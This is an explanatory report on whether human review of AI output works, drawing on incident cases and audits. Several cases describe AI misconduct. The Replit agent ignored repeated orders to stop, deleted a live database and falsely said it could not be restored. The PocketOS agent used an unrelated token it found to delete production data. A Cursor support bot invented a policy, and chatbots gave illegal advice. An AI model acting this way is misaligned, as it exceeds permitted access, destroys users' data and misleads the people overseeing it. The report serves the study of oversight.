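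The survey measures whether organisations believe they check the output, and the recruitment findings show how little review that belief can rest on. A hiring manager who opens the dashboard and selects the top 300 candidates could truthfully say that she checks the output, as could a caseworker who spends thirty seconds on each letter.

The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making; among large firms, the figure was 10%. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead, and takes this to mean that many systems retain some human involvement. But the ICO's recruitment report found that some employers may have used that description for tools that were in fact making the decisions.

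### What a high approval rate can mean

A high approval rate or a low override rate can mean either that the AI's output is good or that nobody is checking it. Software approvals given without comment and recruitment scores accepted without challenge look suspicious, but they can have either explanation.

The best evidence that reviewers can be useful even if they seldom object comes from a medical study of a tool that helps radiologists find blood clots in scans. The tool is not generative AI. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that radiologists overrode the tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 cases and were right nearly nine times out of ten when they did. Hundreds of confirmed clots would have been missed if the hospital had relied on the tool alone.

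The radiologists would have made around 640 overrides, of which about 570 were right. They were clearly still checking, even with an approval rate of 98%. Their overrides did little damage, since only about 70 were wrong.

The override figures leave out cases in which the radiologist and the tool were both wrong, so they do not give a detection rate. With 570 correct overrides, radiologists would have caught 81% of the tool's errors if it made 700, but 41% if it made 1,400. Only an independent check of the scans on which the radiologist and the tool agreed could show which figure is closer to the true rate.

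Radiologists are also unusually well placed to disagree with the tool. They can look at the scan itself, they have long training in reading scans, and the tool answers only one narrow question. A caseworker who has three minutes to review a fluent two-page letter has none of these advantages unless the office provides them.

Rates of disagreement also depend on what an organisation counts. In the hospital pilots, clinicians at first left at least 80% of drafts unused, which would be a very high override rate for a scanning tool. But clinicians may have written their own replies out of habit or taste, so an unused draft is not reliable evidence of an error.

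Approvals are even harder to interpret for AI agents, which may ask permission dozens of times an hour to open a file, run a command or send a message. The record is the same whether a new user reads each request before approving it or an experienced user approves them all by reflex. The experienced user may have good reason to do so, because she has learned which requests are harmless. She may also have switched from checking each step to supervising the agent, which can work for steps she can undo but not for a deletion or an immediate payment.

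An organisation can learn more by checking whether reviewers take more care when the risk is higher. A reviewer who approves routine requests in two seconds but spends a minute on deletions is probably reading the deletion requests, while one who spends two seconds on both probably isn't. The organisation can also compare approval rates before and after a known problem. When the income limit changed in April and the model kept using the old one, a team that was checking the drafts should have rejected more of them that month.

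### Whether reviewers keep the skill to review

All these arrangements rely on people who learned the job before their organisation used generative AI. A caseworker who has written hundreds of letters about housing allowances will often sense that an income limit is wrong, but someone who joined last year and has only corrected drafts may not. It is also unclear how long experienced caseworkers keep this ability without practice.

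Early evidence comes from software engineering, where research cited by He and colleagues found that the ability to check AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widened the gap between them and others. Other work they cite found that the extra output shifts maintenance onto a shrinking number of experienced reviewers. At the company they studied, AI increased managers' output by about 86%, more than any other group's. Many of these managers had previously shipped little code, so the number of people writing code was growing faster than the number who could judge it.

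Evidence that skills decline is weaker. He and colleagues support the claim that long reliance on AI erodes skills by citing a conceptual framework, which explains how skills could decline but doesn't measure whether they do. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later had to extend AI-assisted code were at no disadvantage in maintaining it.

The World Economic Forum article is more hopeful, arguing that judgement sharpens with age and experience, but only with deliberate training. It adds that chronic overload and the temptation to accept polished answers can wear judgement down. Many reviewers now face both of these pressures.

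An office could look for a decline by having each caseworker handle a few claims a month without the AI and tracking their accuracy. A drop would not be proof by itself, because the claims might have become harder, the workload might have grown, or more experienced staff might have left. A comparison with colleagues who had not yet started using the system would help separate these explanations, but the office can make it only if it introduces the system in stages.

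Even without a clear result, the unaided claims would be useful as practice for reviewers. Without that practice, reviewers would increasingly learn the rules from the drafts they are supposed to correct. The office would have to count the time spent on unaided claims as part of the time needed for human review.

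## Cases where AI output took effect with no person checking it

Some organisations let AI output take effect without human review, through chatbots that answer the public directly or agents that change live data. Court rulings, audits and the organisations' own statements describe several such cases in enough detail to consider whether a person could have approved every output and whether a cheaper safeguard would have prevented the harm.

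### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered customers with no person checking its replies. It told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gives no reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the discount within a week and did not get it.

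Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and a representative had estimated the reduced fare. Nothing indicates that they discussed applying for it afterwards, and the call did not reveal the chatbot's error. The airline learned of the error when Moffatt sent it a screenshot. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's small claims tribunal.

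In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's reply as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate, or to check one part against another.

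Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two totals in the ruling are each wrong by C$10, and the fares and taxes it lists give damages of C$670.88 rather than C$650.88.

The decision is a limited precedent for generative AI. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so it may have been an older, scripted one. The airline also relied on contract terms that it failed to supply, so a better-prepared company might have had a defence. Still, the reasoning about responsibility would apply equally to a language model.

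Air Canada would have needed employees online at all hours to approve each chatbot reply before a customer saw it, which amounts to running a staffed live chat. It would have been much cheaper to have the chatbot answer any question about bereavement fares by showing the correct rule, which the airline had already written.

### New York City's business chatbot

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that New York City's chatbot was giving businesses illegal advice. It also quoted Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, who said "That can't happen to government" when he mentioned the Air Canada case during a panel discussion.

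The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) presented the chatbot as a pilot to help business owners deal with government. Journalists from the news organisations The Markup and The City tested it in early 2024. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told business owners they could take a share of their employees' tips.

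New York City left its AI chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024) but changed the warning beside it. The new warning told users to "always double-check" the answers through the links provided or on the city's business website (The City, 2024). The Canadian tribunal had just rejected the idea that customers should have to double-check a chatbot's answers. An explicit warning might help a city in court, but a shopkeeper who can check the answers against the law has little need for the chatbot.

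The chatbot still gave inconsistent answers despite the warning. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes auditors asking it about business waste. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question in the same words. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while one about camps for a "5 year old kid" succeeded. The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language. Officials acknowledged the inconsistency and, two years after launch, had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

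The size of the harm is unknown because the audit counted dissatisfied users, not unpaid tips or rejected tenants. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that he would end the chatbot and that it cost the city around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000.

Having an employee approve every answer may have been feasible. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 35 a day. At five minutes each, one employee could have checked them all in about three hours a day. Users would have had to wait for answers, however, and the volume may have been higher in the first months. The city could also have written fixed answers on tips, tenants and other subjects where bad advice leads people to break the law, and used the model for the rest.

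### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched devices. Anysphere used AI as a first filter for support email and sent the AI's replies under the name "Sam". One reply described the logouts as intentional and, as quoted by eWeek, said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". No such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) recounts how the story spread after a user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News.

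Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, but there is no reliable count. Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began to label AI replies. The company traced the logouts to a bug that affected slow connections, and fixed it.

Email can wait an hour, so an employee could have approved the bot's replies, or at least those that stated a rule. The employee might still have missed the error, because Cursor had changed its login security, and someone who knew only that could have found the invented policy believable. A more dependable control would have been to let the bot quote from a list of the company's real policies and require it to pass other questions about rules to a person. Staff would also have learned of the bug sooner, because customers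 stop reporting a fault when they believe it is company policy. The new label shows customers whether AI wrote a reply, but it does not make the reply more accurate.

### A live database within an agent's reach

Unlike false advice, an agent's mistakes can cause harm without a person acting on them, because the agent acts on them itself. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could write code and run commands. It could also change live data, because Replit used the same database for development and for the real app.

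After nine days of work, the agent deleted that database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told it to stop making changes, including eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so much less was lost than it first seemed, though he might have given up if he had believed the agent.

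The agent's false statement, which SaaStr calls a lie, was probably a guess, like those chatbots make when asked for obscure birthdays. By SaaStr's own account, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes, including separate development and live databases and a mode in which the agent only plans. Replit's *Production databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the live database, though for most apps it can read a copy. When a user publishes an update, changes to the structure of the development database are also made to the live one, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

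This is a sensible place for a human check. Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, so approving every command was impractical. Such tools are meant for people without programming experience, who may not recognise a dangerous command but can more easily judge a warning that publishing will delete a table of customers. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion even if nobody had been paying attention.

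### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database to an AI agent on 24 April 2026. The company had a separate test environment, but this did not prevent the loss.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a Cursor agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential that did not match during a routine task in the test environment. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletion. The command took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway stored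 them on the same volume.

Crane discovered the loss quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Abdelwahab, writing later on Railway's blog, reports that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms the recovery. The disruption mostly affected small businesses that had no say in which tools PocketOS used.

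When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken, which he called a confession. A model generates an explanation like this the same way it generates any other text, so the list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. But the written rules in the prompt clearly did not stop the command.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab replies that Railway's API, through which other programs send it commands, carried out a command sent with a valid token, as it always had. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website could undo this within 48 hours, but deletion through the API was immediate. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains it and quotes the documentation's warning that such deletions are permanent. Railway's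 *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour period now applies to the API as well.

A person could easily have reviewed this command, since an agent rarely needs to delete a volume. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent was supposed to be working on test data, so a busy reviewer might have assumed the volume held test data too. Other controls would not have depended on anyone's judgement. A token limited to web addresses would have blocked the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo it. A daily backup stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to a day of bookings.

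Another Railway customer reports a similar incident from early 2026, but with much less evidence (johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). The customer asked the provider's built-in AI agent to analyse a connection error, and it allegedly deleted the database and a disk with about 400 MB of backups. The post is marked "solved" but has no public reply, so it is unclear whether the customer got the data back.

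### What case reports leave out

These reports describe failures without counting the times that nothing went wrong, so they don't show how often failures happen. Two companies could have identical news stories about a single deletion even if one had run 1,000 agent sessions and the other ten million. The first company's deletion rate would be 10,000 times higher.

New York City's technology office claimed that the city's chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded, not by the number of questions people asked. Dividing by questions would have given an accuracy rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

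The ratings from users are even less conclusive. In July and August 2025, 70 users rated the chatbot with a thumbs up or down, and 50 gave a thumbs down. The auditors divide 50 by 70 and find 71% dissatisfied. The office instead divides complaints by all of the chatbot's responses, which gives about 2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and users who believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain.

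Case reports miss errors that nobody noticed. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for more than a year, and Lemkin and Crane could tell their stories to a large audience. A waiter whose employer kept part of his tips on the chatbot's advice may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

Early accounts can also overstate the harm, as Crane's did by stopping before the recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss, although SaaStr got its data back. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". Adding up losses from such entries would give too high a total.

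One case is enough to show that a failure can happen and which control was missing. It provides little evidence about whether employees would have done better, because there is usually no earlier period of human checking for comparison.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use generative AI, does have such an earlier period. A Royal Commission into the scheme published its report in July 2023.

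The government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015, the government expected recipients to explain any discrepancy themselves. If they did not, it spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average. In 2016 it moved the process online and removed staff from most of it. The number of cases rose from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

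Averaging produces false debts for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Her average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so the system counts A$500 as undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed.

The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. The Commission heard from mothers who linked their sons' suicides to the debts. Recipients complained within months of the online launch, and the national ombudsman investigated in 2017. The government kept using averages until 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later repaid the money it had collected.

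The removal of staff was one of several changes made at once, so all this cannot be attributed to it alone. The government also shifted the burden of proof to recipients and greatly increased the number of cases. Staff still handled cases by hand in 2015, and the debts they calculated from averages were also unlawful. An official who approved each debt by checking the arithmetic would have found no error.

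Properly investigating every case would have caught the false debts, but at two hours per case, 20,000 cases a week would have needed more than 1,000 full-time employees. The government could instead have claimed a debt only when it had evidence of what the person earned in the relevant fortnights. Its lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might not be consistent with social security law.

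## Cases where a person was responsible for checking and errors got through

Unlike Air Canada, where nobody had to approve what the chatbot told customers, some organisations made people responsible for checking AI output, and false statements still reached ministers, judges and the public. Most known cases involve references, because an outsider can show that a book does not exist. Omissions are harder to notice and rarely make the news, so these cases can't show which errors reviewers miss most often.

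### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte's team proposed analysing the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. The department assessed the proposal and accepted it.

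The errors came from a clerical use of AI after the review was complete. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explains that its staff used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the software a full list of sources, the draft citations and an instruction to follow a style guide. Every team member had been trained to check AI output against source materials, and staff reviewed this output, but they corrected only some of the errors. The department had assessed a different, more ambitious use of AI.

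Six footnotes in the final report, dated 4 July 2025, each cited page numbers from a book about the welfare agency Centrelink that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford was said to have written. She never wrote it. The report also quoted the judge in the *Amato* case, in which the government conceded in 2019 that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful. The journalist who looked up the court's orders found neither the quotation nor the two paragraphs cited as its source.

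Two simple comparisons, neither requiring knowledge of welfare law, might have exposed both problems. Staff could have checked the output for titles that were not on the complete source list given to the software, and checked the shortened summary for quotations that were not in the longer one. These checks would have failed if the false material was there before staff used AI, but Deloitte does not explain the errors that way.

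#### Five checks of one report

The review by Deloitte's team was one of at least five checks. Most of the others can be reconstructed from emails and a checking table that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released.

| When | Who checked | What they looked at | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Deloitte's team | The AI output | Invented works and a false quotation |
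| 1 July 2025 | Employment department | Broken links and page numbers | Invented works, which had no links |
| 22 August | Deloitte | Four sources that a journalist had queried | The false quotation |
| After 22 August | Employment department | Each reference in turn | A wrong report number, in two footnotes of five |
| September | Reviewers under Deloitte's chief risk officer | Both documents Deloitte had delivered | Unspecified errors, corrected in February 2026 |

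Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems. Nine were about broken links, so someone had evidently clicked through the footnotes. That check could not catch Crawford's supposed book, because the report cited it without a link.

On the day the journalist's questions arrived, Deloitte wrote that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Its corrections covered only the four sources in question, and its letter did not mention AI. Five days later the journalist asked about the judge's quotation, which was in the main text. It would have been safer to respond to one invented source by distrusting everything that went through the same process.

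The department's own check was the most thorough of those it documents. The department marked about a third of some 140 entries for the final report as needing review, often for small faults such as a misspelt name, and could not find about a dozen of the works. The report gave the wrong number for a 2017 ombudsman's report in five footnotes, but the department's table flags only three of them. The table also marks the same article as accurate in two entries that name different journals. These errors got through even though whoever compiled the table was checking the references one by one and already knew that some were false.

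Deloitte's corrections also raise doubt about whether the report's writers used the sources they cited. Deloitte replaced an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, on lessons from the social security system, with a real article by her about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, from another journal and another year. The replacement looks like a different source rather than a corrected title. Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who alerted the media, said the report's writers had cited his colleagues' work without reading it, according to The Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. The corrected footnotes can't settle the matter, because citing a real source does not prove that anyone used it.

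Rudge had recognised the first false title at once. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside Crawford's field. A reviewer who did not know the field would have seen a plausible title from a real publisher.

#### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) disputed this, writing that nobody had told it AI was the cause. It added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte's September list of changes to the report included a new disclosure of the agreed AI work on the code, but no disclosure of the AI work on citations, which had caused the errors.

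The news site iAfrica puts the refund at $290,000 out of $440,000, but according to the Associated Press, US$290,000 is the whole A$440,000 fee converted into US dollars. The employment department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment, A$97,587.11. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the fee. The officials also said they had learned of the errors from the media.

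The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another version replaced the corrected September report on 3 February 2026, but it does not say what had been wrong.

### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte Canada wrote a 526-page health care staffing plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid about C$1.6 million for it. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported in November 2025 that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to.

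The plan used two of the false references to support claims about money. It cited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and her colleagues for the claim that paying nurses to stay costs less than replacing them. MacLeod said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. A supposed co-author of the other article said she had worked with only three of the six people listed with her.

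Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it for a small number of citations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations and stood by its recommendations. Even if the recommendations were sound, some of the evidence the province had paid for was missing.

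Months earlier, the province had published a ten-year education plan that also contained false citations. Its authors later said the government had probably introduced the errors after they submitted their draft. The education department appeared to confirm this when it called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

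On that account, the errors would still have appeared even if the authors had checked every reference perfectly. The Australian report has the same weakness, since Deloitte's staff used AI on the citations after the substantive work was done. Reviewers tend to concentrate on the argument while it is taking shape and treat later changes as tidying up. If a tool can still change the text after approval, the reviewer may not have approved the final version. The same problem would arise in the benefits office if a caseworker approved a letter and a program then rewrote it in plainer English.

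Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte had no terms on AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Bidders must now declare any intended use of AI, and the province can refuse or audit it. The declaration would help only if it covered small jobs such as formatting references. Australia's employment department had discussed AI with Deloitte in advance but still did not hear about the relevant use.

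Penalties have been slow. In March 2026 the province was still considering compensation. Brake's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report, but watchdog CPA NL says* (2026) reports that the provincial accounting body could not investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the report.

### Admitted and suspected use of AI

A false reference doesn't prove that someone used AI, because people also misremember titles and copy one another's mistakes. The evidence for AI use is stronger in some cases than in others.

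| Document | False or wrong references | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | About a dozen works the department could not find | Deloitte admitted it |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Four | Deloitte admitted it for some citations |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least six invented, of 67 | The minister called it the most plausible explanation |
| ENISA threat report | 26 wrong, of 492 footnotes | ENISA admitted it |
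| US "Make America Healthy Again" report | Nonexistent studies and muddled authors | Suspected from traces in web addresses |

South Africa withdrew its draft policy on AI in late April 2026. The civil rights group Article One had identified at least six invented sources in it, and the news outlet News24 reported that several of the cited journals were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought it most plausible that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, which implies that checking the draft was formally someone's job.

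ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, admitted that AI had produced false sources in two threat reports it published in 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, counted 26 wrong footnotes in one of the reports. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, blamed the lack of a mandatory verification step. Her explanation fits the errors, but it comes from outside the agency.

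The *Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the White House's May 2025 report on children's health contained "oaicite", a marker many people associate with ChatGPT. The press secretary described the errors as formatting issues, and a revised version appeared within hours. The marker makes AI use likely for those references, but it doesn't show who used AI or whether anyone reviewed the result.

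A few hours of checking would probably have revealed errors in both documents. The students in the HalluHard study needed five minutes per claim. At that rate, one person could have checked all 67 South African sources in under six hours. A random sample of 20 would have taken an hour and 40 minutes, with an 89% chance of including at least one of the six invented sources. For ENISA's report, a sample of 50 footnotes would have taken about four hours, with about a 94% chance of including a wrong one.

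Checking a sample of citations can work well as a first step, because one invented source is reason enough to check the rest. It works less well when false references are rare. If Deloitte's Canadian report had 400 citations and four were false, a sample of 50 would include at least one false citation only about two times in five. To catch such rare errors reliably, the office would have to check every citation, or have software look up each title and pass the ones it can't find to a person.

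### What checking a link can mean

The contractor for Australia's trial of age-verification technology said that people had checked every link, but errors got through. People can check that every link opens and still miss errors, because the page may not be the work named in the footnote or may not support the sentence that cites it.

The Canadian health report, for example, cited an article on the stress that respiratory therapists suffered during the pandemic. The link led to the right journal's website but to an article about something else, and the journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the article Deloitte named. A check for dead links would have missed the error, but a reviewer who read the title on the page would have caught it within seconds.

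An organisation that promises to check its references should therefore say which of these checks its staff do. Reading the source takes longest, but only this check would catch a real article that contradicts the claim. In Australia, the journalist had also asked why Deloitte cited the welfare scholar Terry Carney in support of a recommendation that his argument seemed to oppose. Deloitte replied that the conflict was largely academic, and correcting the article's title did not resolve the dispute.

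### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, so a named person is always responsible. The best-known early failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, which invented several cases. A colleague admitted to practise in that court signed the brief without looking them up. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and believed its assurance that they were. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

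In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a claim about emergency housing. The barrister was suspected of using AI but denied it. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

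Reviewers can also misplace their trust in work from another firm. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into a brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When the court-appointed official asked about two citations, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained other false material. Deloitte's first correction in Australia had been similarly limited.

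Penalties have become heavier since *Mata*. The lawyers in *Lacey* had to pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. For a lawyer at a large firm, being removed from a client's case and having to explain why is probably worse than paying a $5,000 fine, as in *Mata*.

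Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented. It had passed 1,000 entries by 2026. Many of the people involved had no lawyer, so the total is not a count of failed professional reviews. Like other case reports, the database misses errors that nobody noticed, and it also misses errors that a judge noticed but did not write about. The total could rise because lawyers are becoming more careless, because more people use AI, or because judges look harder, so it can't show whether the heavier penalties work.

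### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, an English force, advised the local safety group that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. Its material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told a parliamentary committee that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected his account and attributed the error to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

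The officer who found the supposed match, the colleagues who prepared the advice and the group that received it could all have checked within a minute whether the two well-known football clubs had played each other. The false match also supported the advice, and people seldom look for reasons to doubt evidence that supports their view.

Each later reader had some reason to think that an earlier one had checked. A safety group expects the police to have verified their intelligence, and a department expects a consulting firm to have read its sources. A footnote with an author, a year and page numbers encourages this assumption because, until recently, it usually meant that someone had opened the book. Language models can produce such footnotes without anyone having done so.

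Naming a responsible person helps to some extent. When nobody is assigned to open the sources, as seems to have happened with several of the government documents, everyone can assume that someone else did it. But the lawyers in *Mata* and *Ayinde* were named individuals who had professional duties and faced penalties, and they still relied on a colleague, a client or the software itself. To find out whether anyone checked a signed document, a manager would have to ask who opened each source and what they found.

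### Lawyers who rewrite AI-drafted bills

The Office of the Legislative Counsel in the US House of Representatives employs lawyers to turn members' proposals into bills. More and more members' offices send it drafts written with ChatGPT or Claude. The lawyers find wrong terms and incorrect citations of earlier statutes in these drafts, and reviewing and rewriting them takes longer than writing the bills themselves would have. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes this to sources who spoke to Politico, so the evidence is reported experience rather than measurement.

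Many of the errors would look harmless to a reader without legal training. Wade Ballou, who headed the office until 2024, said that AI can't determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A draft may also define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Only someone who knows why lawyers usually write a longer definition would notice the problem.

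Unlike the other reviewers, these reviewers draft law professionally, can rewrite whatever they like, and do not treat the incoming text as already approved by an expert. They clearly find many errors, but nobody has counted the ones they miss, so their detection rate is unknown.

The extra work falls on people other than those who save time. Suppose a member's office would need six hours to prepare a proper proposal, and the lawyers ten hours to turn it into a bill. With AI, the member's staff need one hour and the lawyers need 14. The two offices together save an hour, but the lawyers have 40% more work per bill. They also receive more bills, because each one is now easier to start. If the number of lawyers stays the same, they will eventually have to read faster.

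The sources also said that congressional staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the subject as deeply. That makes the lawyers' task harder, and extra time can't fully solve the problem, because a lawyer who finds an ambiguous clause has to ask the member's office which meaning it intended, and the person who answers may not have thought about it.

The office hopes that its own software will help. A working group there has developed a tool that shows how a proposal would change existing law. If the tool can't determine where a change belongs, it returns an error rather than a guess. The lawyer then knows which passage to check, which she can't tell from a chatbot's draft.

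## What a complete framework would contain, worked through for one public service

Organisations often assume that people can check AI output simply because someone has told them to. In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS rejects twelve assumptions of this kind. Two concern the system, which supposedly meets only the conditions its designers planned for and hands unusual cases to a person. Three concern the reviewers, who supposedly know what to do, are in a fit state to do it and want to protect the people affected. The other seven concern how people and systems work together:

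- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Reviewers have the authority to disagree.
- People and machines do better together.
- Reviewers have a workable way to override the system.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a faulty system.

Several of these assumptions proved wrong at the same time in Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a person's group. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

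The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers decent working conditions, enough time, training, and the freedom to overrule the system without fear of consequences. When an error gets through, the organisation should examine its own procedures before it blames the reviewer. The EDPS also asks for decisions that reviewers can understand and a clear screen that does not overload them. It recommends audits, sampling, second reviewers and planted test items. It leaves the numbers to each organisation, so the benefits office, with its 10,000 AI-drafted letters a month, has to work out its own.

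### Before the first letter

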